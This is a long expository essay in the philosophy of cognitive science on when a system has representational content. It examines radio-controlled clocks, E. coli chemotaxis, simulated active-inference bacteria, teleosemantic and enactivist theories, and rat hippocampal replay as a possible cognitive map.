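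A radio-controlled clock sets itself by a broadcast time signal and keeps time by itself between broadcasts. The hypothesis that it holds an estimate of the time yields testable predictions. If someone jams the signal for a week, the clock should drift slightly, then jump to the right time when the signal returns. If someone broadcasts a false time, the clock should follow the false time until it receives a true signal. So the clock seems to have a model, though only of a single quantity.

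Some will think this standard is still too easy to meet. Seth and colleagues themselves say that having a model comes in degrees, and they connect its richer forms with imagination and thinking about what might have happened. But the radio-controlled clock differs from the doorstop because anyone can find out, by jamming and faking signals, that it has something an ordinary kitchen clock lacks, and the result doesn't depend on which good set they choose.

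When a clock is an hour slow, the experiments reveal only a difference between its display and the time. The standard that makes this difference an error comes from the clock's makers and the people who use it to catch trains. A bacterium has neither makers nor users, so if its states can be wrong about anything, the standard must come from somewhere else.

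## A bacterium swimming towards food: content from biological function

Evolution may set the standard for what counts as an error in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, because its ancestors survived and multiplied partly by swimming towards food. Teleosemantics, a family of theories that became prominent in the 1980s, builds on this idea by holding that what a state is about depends on what it has the function of indicating or bringing about. *E. coli* is a good test case because biologists know its machinery in great detail, so a disagreement about what its states mean is unlikely to come from ignorance of how they work.

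### Running, tumbling and a few seconds of memory

*E. coli* can't steer towards a target. It swims using long filaments called flagella. When these rotate counterclockwise, they form a bundle and drive the cell forward in a "run". When they rotate clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles", which leaves it facing in a new direction. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second. The cell tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so its runs in good directions last longer and it moves up the gradient overall. Biologists call this movement chemotaxis.

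Receptors in the cell's membrane bind attractants such as aspartate, an amino acid. Binding inhibits an enzyme called CheA, which otherwise attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. With phosphate attached, CheY drifts to the motors and makes tumbling more likely. When attractant increases, less CheY carries phosphate, so the cell runs longer before it tumbles.

The cell also needs a record of the recent past to tell whether conditions are improving. One enzyme adds methyl groups to the receptors and another removes them. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes a feedback in which the first enzyme works mainly on inactive receptors and makes them more active, while the second works mainly on active receptors and makes them less active. If the attractant rises and then stays high, CheA's activity drops at once, then slowly recovers as methyl groups build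 up. Until it recovers, methylation still reflects the old concentration while binding reflects the new one, and CheA responds to the difference.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured this recovery in single cells and found that it takes about seven seconds. The signal that matters for climbing, they argue, is the rate of change of the logarithm of the concentration:

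s = d(log c)/dt

On this measure, a rise from 10 units to 11 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 110 in the same time. In a gradient about a centimetre long, a typical cell gets only about 0.01 bits of information per second about s, so a one-second run gives it a hundredth of the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The cell still climbs at close to the highest speed that this much information allows. Mattingly and colleagues found that in shallow gradients it encodes roughly a hundred times less information than the random arrival of molecules would permit, because its own signalling is noisy. Physicists had long suspected that these random arrivals limit what the cell can sense.

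One could describe the methylation level as a prediction that the concentration will stay the same, and CheA's response as a prediction error, though this prediction never varies. Unlike some simulated bacteria, the cell doesn't learn from experience what running or tumbling will do.

### Simulated bacteria that learn

Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, simulated agents that had to learn the effects of their own actions. At each step an agent observes either a positive or a negative chemical gradient. It then either runs, which moves it one unit forward, or tumbles, which turns it in a random direction. It starts with random beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to a positive gradient, given whether the current gradient is positive or negative. Its model assigns a high prior probability to observing positive gradients,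 which serves as its goal.

An active-inference agent scores each action by adding two quantities:

score = expected information about the model + expected ln P(observation)

Tschantz and colleagues call the first quantity epistemic value and the second instrumental value. Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving out a scaling factor, that the agent's prior gives positive gradients a probability of 0.9. It wrongly believes that running will lead to a positive gradient with probability 0.4, and that tumbling will do so with probability 0.5. The instrumental values are then

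run: 0.4 × ln 0.9 + 0.6 × ln 0.1 = −1.42

tumble: 0.5 × ln 0.9 + 0.5 × ln 0.1 = −1.20

An agent that considers only its goal will favour tumbling, and it won't discover its mistake if it never runs. But suppose that after many tumbles it expects to learn only 0.01 nats from another tumble and 0.30 from a run. The full scores are −1.12 for running and −1.19 for tumbling, so it favours running and finds out what running does.

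Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning, training 300 models with each. They measured a model's accuracy by its divergence from a model with the same structure and unlimited training data. To test the models, they switched learning off, placed each agent 400 units from the source and gave it 1,000 steps. All the agents chose actions by the full score during the test, so that only their models differed. The last column of the table shows how many agents moved more than 50 units towards the source in this test after 4,000 steps of learning.

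| What the agent pursued while learning | Accuracy of its model | Agents that could climb |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal only | Lowest | 64% |
| Information only | Highest | 100% |
| Nothing (random actions) | About equally high | 100% |
| Both (active inference) | In between | 100% |

The active-inference agents needed the fewest learning steps to become good climbers, although their models were less accurate than those of the agents that explored or acted at random. Among the purely goal-directed agents, 36% failed to climb, and extending the learning period to 10,000 steps didn't help. In one of the failed models, Tschantz and colleagues found the same mistake as in the invented example. The agent "believed" that tumbling was the better way to stay in a positive gradient, so it tumbled continually.

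Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the active-inference models support adaptive behaviour "*because of*" their departure from accuracy, not just in spite of it. The results support the narrower claim that the inaccuracy was a side effect of useful practice. These agents spent much of their practice running up the gradient, and they learned more than any other group about the effects of doing so. They learned less about other situations because they practised them less, and that ignorance did nothing by itself to move them towards the source. The purely goal-directed agents had the least accurate models and did worst.

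Tschantz and colleagues also count the agent's prior as a misrepresentation, because positive gradients become as common as the prior implies only when the agent acts to make them so. But the prior works as a preference, and a preference can differ from current conditions without being mistaken, as when a thermostat is set to 20 °C in a room at 15 °C.

The content of the rest of the model is harder to determine. It has one variable with two values, which Tschantz and colleagues label as positive and negative gradients, and it contains no map or position for the agent or the source. Real *E. coli* compares concentrations over time, but in the simulation the gradient is positive exactly when the agent faces the source. The variable could therefore just as well mean "facing the source", and running the simulation could not distinguish the two meanings. "Food ahead" has even less support, because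 the agents never eat or starve.

### Functions and mistakes

Real bacteria do eat and starve, and teleosemantics starts from what their states have done for them. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping kept the owners of earlier hearts alive and so helps explain why there are hearts today. A heart that stops beating still has this function, so we can say it has failed. Teleosemantics explains misrepresentation as a similar kind of failure. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, explain that these "proper functions" can also come from learning. A rat keeps pressing a lever because earlier presses brought food, so getting food becomes a function of the habit.

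The philosopher Ruth Millikan applies this idea to signals. Her theory requires a sender that produces a signal and a receiver that acts on it, both shaped by selection to work together. In *E. coli*, one can treat the receptors and CheA as the sender, the level of active CheY as the signal, and the motors as the receiver. The motors can't detect food and respond only to CheY. Continuing to run when active CheY was low helped the cell's ancestors if there was more food in that direction. For Millikan, a signal's content is the condition that must hold for the receiver's response to succeed in the way that selection favoured. A low level of active CheY therefore means something like "more food this way" and also "keep going". Pain and Mann call the first relation descriptive and the second directive, and note that the two are tightly coupled in simple systems.

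Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, began with what a state indicates. On his theory, when learning puts a state in control of a movement because the state indicates some condition, the state gains the function of indicating that condition. The state is the triggering cause of each later movement. The fact that it indicated the condition is a structuring cause, which explains why this state controls this movement. An individual *E. coli* inherits its chemotaxis rather than learning it, so extending Dretske's theory to bacteria requires replacing learning with natural selection.

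Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske faces a dilemma. If a state must indicate a condition perfectly during learning, its content is clear, but it can't be wrong until the animal leaves the environment in which it learned, whereas real animals make mistakes while learning. If imperfect indication is enough, such mistakes are possible, but the state will indicate many things to some degree. For example, a state that controls a bird's pecking may indicate a housefly, a fly, prey and a small dark speck, and the correlations alone don't determine which of these it represents.

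### Food, or a molecule that usually accompanies it

For *E. coli*, experiments can separate the candidates. As *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* recounts, the biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that some chemicals attract the bacterium although it can't metabolise them, while others that it metabolises extensively don't attract it. The disjunction problem therefore arises when a cell climbs a gradient of an attractant it can't use. Its signal is correct if it means "more of this molecule", wrong if it means "more food", and correct if it means "more food or more of a useless attractant".

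Millikan's theory suggests that the bacterium's signal represents food, because attractants with no food value did not help the cell's ancestors. Karen Neander, a philosopher who defended a different version of teleosemantics, gave more weight to what a sensory system can detect. Frogs snap at pellets as readily as at flies, and Neander argued that their visual states represent something small, dark and moving. The same reasoning suggests that the bacterium's signal represents the attractant molecule.

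Both answers rely on real facts about selection, which favoured a receptor that binds aspartate because aspartate led to nourishment. If aspartate had been useless and had not accompanied anything useful, the response to it would probably not have spread. If another molecule had been the better guide to food, a receptor for that molecule could have spread instead. These counterfactuals favour food as the content, but it is hard to stop the argument there, since food mattered only because it helped the cell to survive and divide. A defender of "food" therefore has to explain why the content is food and not a later effect, such as survival.

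Shah, Xu and Sourjik (2025), in *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides*, identified a new class of chemicals to which *E. coli* responds, which cells use to make DNA. They note that nobody yet knows the full range of chemicals that the chemotaxis system senses, which limits what biologists can say about its role in the bacterium's life. In some other bacteria, according to *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, metabolism itself influences swimming, and there is some evidence of this in *E. coli* too. A cell that responds to whether a chemical actually nourishes it is less likely to swim towards a useless attractant.

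### Swampman

Teleosemantics makes content depend on the past. In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp, destroying him and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into a perfect physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and greets Davidson's friends. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on a strictly historical theory his states have no functions and he has no beliefs about the house or the friends. Many people find this hard to believe, because he gets to the house as reliably as Davidson did.

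Millikan accepts the consequence and doesn't think intuitions about such a creature should decide the matter. The British philosopher David Papineau compares teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H₂O. We can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, and this doesn't refute the chemistry. In the same way, an imaginary believer without a history doesn't refute a theory of what beliefs actually are. On Shea's view, functions can also come from an individual's own learning and from what has helped it to persist. Swampman would then start without contents and gain them as he went about his life.

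Papineau's reply works less well for bacteria, because ordinary mutation produces a similar case. At some point a mutation must have produced the first cell in which a certain receptor usefully affected the motors. No ancestor had benefited from this connection, so on a strictly historical theory the cell's signal meant nothing, although the same signal in its distant descendants means there is more food ahead. Defenders can reply that functions emerge gradually, as species do, and that biology doesn't need a sharp first case. This is reasonable, but it limits what content can explain. The first cell and its descendants swim the same way, so the difference in content can't explain what any of them does next. It can only help to explain why so many cells now have this wiring.

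Wu (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, that teleosemantics and several of its rivals explain what a state represents in a system already organised to represent things, but not how a physical system first becomes organised that way.

### Content from future corrections

Buckner proposes looking to future learning instead. On this theory, a representation's content is the property that error-correcting learning would most probably lead it to indicate better in its environment, if learning changes it at all. Suppose someone takes a plastic decoy for a duck. From past experience, they expect quacking and feathers, and when neither appears, they give more weight to quacking in future. Such corrections tend to make the representation a better guide to ducks, so it is already about ducks, and applying it to the decoy is a mistake.

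Buckner's three-year-old daughter once called a tiger a "big kitty". On Buckner's theory, she represented the tiger as a cat and was wrong, because children reliably learn to separate cats from tigers as they correct their representations. If her representation had instead covered everything that triggered it, it would have included tigers, and she would have been right. Each correction compares a present prediction with a present input, so the theory doesn't require the future to act on the present, or any part of the child to know where the corrections will lead.

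The theory also suggests experiments. Ravens guard their hidden food more carefully when another raven is watching, but sceptics argued that they might be responding only to the direction of the other bird's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then steal it. The ravens then hid their own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when another raven was in view, although they couldn't see any bird's gaze. Buckner argues that an animal that can use a new cue in this way represents *seeing* and not just a line of gaze. The experiment makes a fixed response to gaze unlikely, though a sceptic could still say that the ravens follow a broader rule about when food gets stolen.

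Frogs that never stop snapping at pellets don't have this kind of content, though Buckner allows that they may have a more basic kind, which comes from natural selection. *E. coli* appears to be like these frogs. Its methylation system only restores its sensitivity, so the bacterium doesn't learn to ignore a useless attractant, however often it swims towards it.

The simulated agents revise their beliefs about their actions, but an agent that always tumbles never receives the evidence that would correct it, so its most probable future corrections don't lead to the truth about running. Buckner's definition excludes such cases by requiring that the learning be "properly functioning", which calls for an account of what makes learning function properly. If a history of selection does, Buckner's theory also depends on the past, and Swampman is again a problem. If something else does, Swampman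 can have contents from his first moment, since he would correct his mistakes as other people do.

### Prediction errors as signals

Pain and Mann keep Millikan's theory and apply it inside a predictive brain. Predictive processing describes a stack of models in which each level predicts the activity of the one below and receives prediction errors from it. Pain and Mann treat predictions and errors as signals between a sender and a receiver. When a trained rat is about to press a lever, its higher levels predict the sensations of a lever that is already down. This prediction misrepresents the lever, but it also directs the movement that will make it true. Pain and Mann also allow that the prediction may be that the lever will *soon* be down, in which case it need not be false.

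An error signal travelling up the stack is about a prediction, and its content is how far off that prediction was. Pain and Mann therefore call it a metarepresentation, a representation of a representation. The models in the stack instead get their content by resembling the causal structure of the world. Pain and Mann defend this mixture by arguing that cognitive scientists already use several notions of content, and that no single theory is likely to cover them all.

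Their proposal needs an account of a model's proper function. They say this is, at a minimum, to minimise prediction error over the long term, which they take to amount to representing the world accurately. The simulations of Tschantz and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the two are equivalent. Of the four groups of agents, the purely goal-directed ones made the smallest errors when predicting the effects of actions they had chosen themselves, but their models were the least accurate overall. An agent can keep its errors small by taking only actions whose effects it can already predict. Pain and Mann acknowledge that reducing error can sometimes make a model less accurate, as in illusions, but they treat this as an exception. Whether it is an exception seems to depend on how much the agent explores.

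### Attunement without content

Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from an organism's activity in its surroundings, doubt that a bacterium's signals need any content. Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld argue that an organism that minimises free energy keeps itself attuned to its environment rather than testing hypotheses about it. A cyclist who stays upright by constantly adjusting to the road is attuned to it in roughly this sense.

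Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and argue that the most basic minds have no content. In their view, a signal that varies with food is no more true or false than tree rings are. They accept that selection can direct an organism's responses at food, but deny that the organism thereby represents the food as being there. They think content arises only with shared practices, above all language, in which people hold one another to standards of correctness.

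On Maxwell Ramstead, Michael Kirchhoff and Karl Friston's reading of active inference, an organism's internal states encode the recognition distribution q, but nothing inside the organism encodes the generative model. The whole organism enacts the model through the way it lives and acts. This fits *E. coli* fairly well, since its methylation level might play the part of a very simple q, while no part of the cell seems to contain a joint distribution over causes and observations. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* also treats the bacterium as a generative model, though on that account evolution has set the model's priors and the genome encodes them.

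The claim doesn't fit the simulated agents. Their beliefs about running and tumbling are numbers that a program updates and reads before each action. Changing the numbers for running would change what the agent does, just as changing the position stored in a ship's autopilot would turn the ship.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, nevertheless use these agents as a proof of concept for an enactive theory. They distinguish "mere" active inference, which also describes pendulums and Watt's governor, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system selects sequences of actions for their expected consequences. They argue that the simulated agents are adaptive because the agents use changes in free energy as feedback on how well they are doing. But these agents look only one step ahead, and nothing happens to them if they fail to find the source. Kiverstein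 and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation models a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour, not the autonomy of a living body.

### Whether having something at stake is enough

On the enactive theory that Kiverstein and colleagues defend, meaning is relevance to a being that has to keep itself going. The processes in a living cell sustain one another, and they break down if the cell doesn't get what they need. Sugar is therefore good for a bacterium whatever an observer thinks. An engine that runs too fast may be bad for a factory owner, but it can't be bad for the governor, which has no needs.

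This gives the bacterium something like a concern, but it doesn't give its signals truth conditions. Suppose a current sweeps a cell away from sugar while its receptors and motors work perfectly. This is bad for the cell, but the cell hasn't made a mistake. Now suppose another cell follows a useless attractant and happens to swim into sugar. The outcome is good, but if the cell's signal meant "more food this way" when the food was behind it, the signal was false. So whether things go well for an organism doesn't settle whether its signals are true. To give signals truth conditions, a theory must connect a particular signal with a particular condition. Millikan's theory does this by identifying what the motors' response needed in order to succeed. The cell's needs help explain why that condition involves food, but they don't establish the connection by themselves.

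Hutto and Myin can reply that Millikan has only described when the response works, and that calling this condition a "truth condition" adds nothing. They have a point about *E. coli*. The cell tumbles less when attractants increase, and attractants usually accompany food. These two facts explain why it swims as it does, why this usually helps, and why Adler's useless chemicals attract it. A teleosemanticist may answer that, in such a simple creature, content just is this link to food together with the history of selection behind it. The two sides then agree about the mechanism and its history, and much of their remaining dispute is about whether to use the word "content".

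The dispute would have more substance if the signal did more than trigger a single response. *Born to act* notes that bacteria cannot defer action, because signals from their receptors pass directly to their motors. Content would explain more in an animal that could consult an inner state while the food was out of reach, compare ways of getting there, and only then move.

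## A rat planning its route: an inner map as a representation

Unlike *E. coli*, a rat seems able to plan a route using an inner map. In the 1940s the American psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats carry a "cognitive map", because rats that had explored a maze could take shortcuts to food and find new routes when he blocked the old ones. Neuroscientists have since found cells that look like parts of such a map, and have recorded them firing in the order of a path that the rat has not yet taken. The rat is therefore the best-documented case of an animal that might plan with an inner model, although there is much stronger evidence that these sequences occur than that the rat uses them to choose its route.

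### Cells that fire for places

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, fire mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. Each of these place cells has its own patch, or place field, and together the fields cover the space. Cells that sit side by side in the brain needn't have neighbouring fields, so the hippocampus does not contain a miniature picture of the room.

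Place cells also fire for places where the rat is not. While a rat runs, they fire in quick sequences, several each second, that sweep from its position to places ahead. When it pauses or sleeps, they can run through a whole path in about a tenth of a second. Researchers call these compressed paths replay, because the first ones they found repeated routes that the rat had recently run. Replay usually accompanies a sharp-wave ripple, a short burst of fast electrical oscillation in the hippocampus.

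To decode a sequence, researchers first record where each cell fires as the rat moves. They then use Bayes' theorem to infer a series of places from the cells that fire while the rat pauses. This shows that the firing carries information about a path. Baker and colleagues separate that finding from three further questions: whether the information bears on the animal's goals, whether it is in a format that other parts of the brain could use, and whether they do use it. Decoding a path does not settle whether other parts of the brain use the information.

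### A path before the run

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded hippocampal activity from four rats in a square arena two metres wide with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat first searched for liquid chocolate in a well it couldn't predict, then got more by returning to a "home" well, which changed each day. For the first 19 trials of a day, the unpredictable well was always a new one, so every trip home was a new combination of start and finish. The rats reached the home well faster and by shorter paths than the other wells, which indicates that they remembered where home was and could not detect the chocolate from a distance.

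Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 cells at once over two days and found 2,028 sequences that traced a continuous path while the rat was still. The average sequence lasted 104 milliseconds, and the paths were between 40 centimetres and 2 metres long. When the rat was away from home, its sequences ended at the home well more often than at any other well, and this remained true on the second day, when the home well had moved. The sequences also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even during the first 19 trials. The rats showed no tendency to face the way they were about to go, so the sequences weren't simply depicting whatever lay in front of the rat.

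Recent rewards alone would not explain these results well. The rat had just drunk chocolate at the previous unpredictable well, yet its sequences did not favour that well. When a rat next went somewhere other than the home well, its sequences tended to match the path it then took and featured the home well less.

Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, changed the goal but not the route. Nine rats ran back and forth on a straight track with ten wells. One of the reward locations moved to a different well for the second block of trials and moved back for the third. In the three seconds before a run, the rats' sequences shifted towards the new goal in the second block and away from it in the third, although the rats were waiting at the same starting wells.

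### The hippocampus as a generative model

Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, propose that the hippocampus both infers hidden causes and generates new data from them. The hidden cause may be the rat's location, or something more abstract, such as which of two situations it is in. On this view, place cells carry the result of an inference from sights, sounds and other evidence. "Splitter cells" support the proposal, because they fire differently at the same spot in a T-shaped maze depending on whether the rat will turn left or right. Replay, on the same view, consists of samples from the model, some of which trace shortcuts and other paths the rat has never travelled.

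Nalluru and colleagues, however, doubt that replay is a plan for the next move. They suggest that it trains the model on real and imaginary paths so that the animal chooses better later. An experiment in *Offline generative network reconfiguration* fits this suggestion. Stopping ripples while four rats slept or rested after learning interfered with the rapid learning that earlier experience normally makes possible.

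Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, built a computer model that shows how a map could produce such paths. Each location has a code s, which is a pattern of activity across simulated grid cells (neurons that fire at regularly spaced points). While exploring, the model learns a matrix W that converts a small change in the code into the movement that caused it. To imagine a route to a goal with code s*, it calculates

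a = W(s* − ŝ) + noise

Here ŝ is the code for the currently imagined location, and a is an imagined movement. A second component predicts the code for the location this movement would lead to. The prediction becomes the new ŝ, and the calculation repeats, so the imagined location moves step by step towards the goal.

With plenty of noise, the imagined paths vary in much the same way as those Pfeiffer and Foster decoded. Some cross the quarter of the arena that Lin and colleagues closed off during learning. When obstacles repel the imagined movements, the paths go around them, as the paths decoded from real rats do. The model shows that a map and a simple rule for using it would be enough to generate the sequences, though the hippocampus may generate them another way.

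### What counts as an inner map

Philosophers have a precise notion of an inner map, the structural representation. It has parts that are related to one another as the parts of its target are, and a system uses it because of that match. Facchin, in *Are generative models structural representations?*, takes the definition of the match from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Let V be a set of objects in the vehicle and O a set of objects in the target, each with relations among its members. The two are structurally similar if:

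1. at least some objects in V map one-to-one onto objects in O;
2. at least some relations in V map one-to-one onto relations in O;
3. whenever one of these relations holds between objects in V, the corresponding relation holds between the corresponding objects in O.

The corresponding relations can be of different kinds. On some sea charts, for example, a darker blue stands for deeper water.

Matches like this are easy to find, so Shea adds that a match must be exploitable. The system's later processing must be systematically sensitive to the relations in V, and the objects and relations in O must matter to the system. If the wiring in a rat's liver happened to match the layout of a maze, it would be a map for the rat only if something in the rat responded to that wiring.

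The Polish philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski builds these ideas into four conditions, which he models on ordinary maps. For a state R inside a system S to represent a target T structurally, all four must hold:

- **Similarity:** R is structurally similar to T.
- **Guidance:** R guides S's actions towards T.
- **Decoupling:** R can guide them while decoupled from T.
- **Error detection:** S can detect R's errors about T.

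Decoupling is weak if R and T are not in causal contact, and strong if the whole system S is out of causal contact with T, as when a hiker plans a route at home.

### A yard with four places

Suppose a rat lives in a square yard with a burrow, a log, a trough and some food at its corners, in that order. Open paths run along three sides, from burrow to log, log to trough, and trough to food. Fences block the fourth side and both diagonals.

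The rat has four groups of cells, b, l, t and f, and each group fires at one corner. Strong connections join b to l, l to t, and t to f. Mapping the groups onto the corners, and "strongly connected" onto "joined by an open path", satisfies the three clauses of the definition. When the rat plans a trip, activity spreads from the group for its current corner, and the rat follows the shortest chain to f. From the burrow this chain is b–l–t–f, which takes the rat to the food. The table shows what happens if we add one false connection.

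| False connection | Planned route from the burrow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | log, trough, food | The rat reaches the food |
| l–f | log, food | It turns off at the log and meets a fence |
| b–t | trough, food | It sets off across the yard and meets a fence |
| b–f | food | It heads straight for the food and meets a fence |

Anyone who knows which connection is false can predict where the rat will go wrong. But a false connection doesn't always cause an error. A rat that starts at the trough goes directly to the food even if its map contains the false connection l–f, so one successful trip is poor evidence that a map is accurate.

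O'Brien and Opie's definition rules out false connections but allows missing ones. A map without l–t therefore still passes, although the rat cannot use it to plan the trip from the burrow. The definition also requires a match only for "at least some" objects, so a partly wrong map can still be a map. For example, a map with the false connection l–f fails the third clause for all four groups together but passes it for b, l and t. But the connection l–f is an *error* only if something makes it about this yard and not about a similar yard without that fence.

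### Whether the sequences guide the rat

Real place cells meet the similarity condition fairly clearly. The relevant relation is their firing order, since cells with neighbouring fields tend to fire one after another within a sequence. The decoupling condition is harder to assess. A sequence that ends at an unmarked home well on the other side of the arena is not a response to anything the rat can currently detect there. But the rat is still in the arena, so the decoupling is not strong. Rats sometimes replay a different environment from the one they are in, which looks like strong decoupling, but the sequence is not guiding them at the time.

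Guidance is the most disputed condition. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, tested four rats in a maze with eight arms. One arm supplied a large reward until the rat had collected it between 4 and 15 times, and then the reward moved to another arm without warning. The rat had to wait before each choice, which gave it time to replay its options. Replaying an arm made the rat neither more nor less likely to choose it. The rats more often replayed arms that had reliably supplied food in the past and arms that they hadn't visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to maintain memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

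They also point out that earlier experiments made it hard to distinguish a future goal from a place where the rat had previously found food. Pfeiffer and Foster's home well, for example, was both. But this doesn't explain why the sequences in Pfeiffer and Foster's rats also matched trips to other places. The results may differ because Gillespie's rats chose among eight familiar arms, while Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to work out new routes across an open floor, which may call for more planning.

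Recordings alone can't show that the sequences affect what the rat does, so Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, interrupted ripples in awake rats. The rats ran on a W-shaped track and had to alternate between the two outer arms, returning to the centre arm each time. Whenever the equipment detected a ripple, an electrical pulse ended it within 25 milliseconds and suppressed hippocampal firing for about a tenth of a second. One control group received the pulses too late to affect the ripples, and another had no implants. All six rats with interrupted ripples were slower than all eight control rats to learn which outer arm to visit, a choice that requires remembering the last one. They learned normally to return to the centre, which was always the correct move from an outer arm, and their place fields remained stable.

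This is good evidence that something about ripples contributes to the choice. It doesn't show that the path in the sequence contributes, because the pulse wipes out any sequence, whatever path it depicts. Widloski and Foster (2025) also found, in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, that replay can occur without a ripple.

Golipour and colleagues came closer to changing the content alone. In four rats, they used light to silence the nucleus reuniens, a part of the brain that connects the frontal cortex with the hippocampus. The sequences were then less biased towards the goal well that changed between blocks, while the place cells still indicated the rat's position accurately. The rats performed correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% without silencing, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, rats with hippocampal damage can learn tasks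 on this track, so the task may be too easy to reveal any benefit of planning.

A more direct test, following the yard example, would be to make a rat's sequences run to the wrong well and see whether the rat goes there. Without such a result, the claim that the sequences guide the rat is plausible but unproven.

Replay could also guide choices indirectly. *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection* (2026) describes a simulation in which place cells connect to cells that select movements. Replay activates the appropriate movement cells for each place, and the simulated animal finds shortcuts. If replay strengthens similar connections in real rats, it could shape a choice made an hour later without predicting the rat's next choice. Gładziejewski's condition sets no time limit, so Gillespie's results don't rule out indirect guidance.

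### The job description challenge

In 2007 the American philosopher William Ramsey challenged theorists to explain what a state does inside a system that makes it work as a representation. Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, makes this "job description challenge" central to his case against inner representations. To meet it, a state must do more than respond to one thing and cause another. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge, but saying that the pin represents the trigger explains nothing more. Ramsey thought that many supposed representations in the brain were relays of this kind, but that map-like states could meet the challenge because a map has a recognisable job, standing in for the terrain.

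Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, support this answer by arguing that structural similarity is a cause of success. They use an interventionist account of causation, on which one factor is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second. In the yard, a rat with the false connection l–f fails to reach the food from the burrow. It succeeds if we remove that connection, or if we leave its brain alone and open the fence between the log and the food. Opening the fence between the burrow and the trough doesn't help, because the rat still turns off at the log. The interventions that work restore the match between the yard and the part of the map that the rat is using.

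The rat's movements can be explained without the match. Its connections send it towards the fence and the fence stops it, and it leaves the log in the same direction whether the fence is there or not. One might therefore object that the match doesn't do anything. But Gładziejewski and Miłkowski want to explain the rat's success, which depends on the yard as well as the brain. The match gives a single explanation of why each rat in the table fails where it does and which change to the yard would help it.

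Similarity can cause success without representation, though. A key works because its ridges match the pins of a lock, but we don't usually think the key represents the lock. The decoupling condition excludes the key because a key works only when it is in the lock. But if a rat really plans with its map, it uses the map before it reaches the places on it.

### Too many matches

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any collection with enough members has any given structure if we can choose the relation freely. For example, we can list Napoleon, the Moon, a teaspoon and the number seven, and define a relation that links each item only to the next. The four groups of cells in the rat are then structurally similar to this list. Facchin acknowledges that, on O'Brien and Opie's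 definition, a similarity might hold between any two systems.

Even if we excluded invented relations and allowed only those that matter in science or everyday life, the rat's map would still match four stations on a railway line. It would also match the yard in two ways, because the chain b–l–t–f has the same shape backwards, with b standing for the food and f for the burrow.

Shea's requirements help more. They rule out railway stations, which, unlike the corners of the yard, don't matter to the rat. The backward reading fails because b fires when the rat is at the burrow, and the rat plans its way to food by finding a chain that ends in f. But these replies rely on correlations and effects on behaviour as well as on structure. Newman's point therefore defeats the claim that structure alone determines content, but not the more modest claim that structure helps determine it.

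Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, measured how much structure can contribute in a simple case. He trained artificial neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output units, and tried to work out which unit stood for which digit using only the similarities between the units' connections. He compared these similarities with the average pattern from five networks whose labels he knew. For networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, he identified every unit correctly. For networks trained without dropout, he identified 38%, against 10% by chance, although they recognised digits about as well. With only two units he did no better than chance, because the similarity between them is the same in both directions.

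A richer structure can therefore leave fewer possible interpretations. In the yard, the backward reading would no longer fit if the paths had different lengths and the map recorded them. But Lässig's method starts with the knowledge that the units stand for digits and with five networks whose labels are known. It shows that structure can be used to select the right answer from a short list, whereas Newman's problem concerns where the list comes from.

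### Maps and detectors

Facchin's dissertation also argues that Gładziejewski's four conditions are too easy to meet, because at least some receptors (states that simply respond to a particular circumstance) satisfy them all. If Ramsey is right that receptors are mere relays, then satisfying the four conditions isn't enough to make a state a representation.

Watt's governor is a detector that meets some of the four conditions. The angles of its arms are structurally similar to the engine's speeds and control the valve, but it fails on decoupling because the arms drop when the spindle stops. On a generous reading, a radio-controlled clock that switches on the heating at seven meets all four, although it seems much simpler than an animal with a map. Its successive readings have the same order as the times of day, and it can run without its radio signal and use the signal to correct itself.

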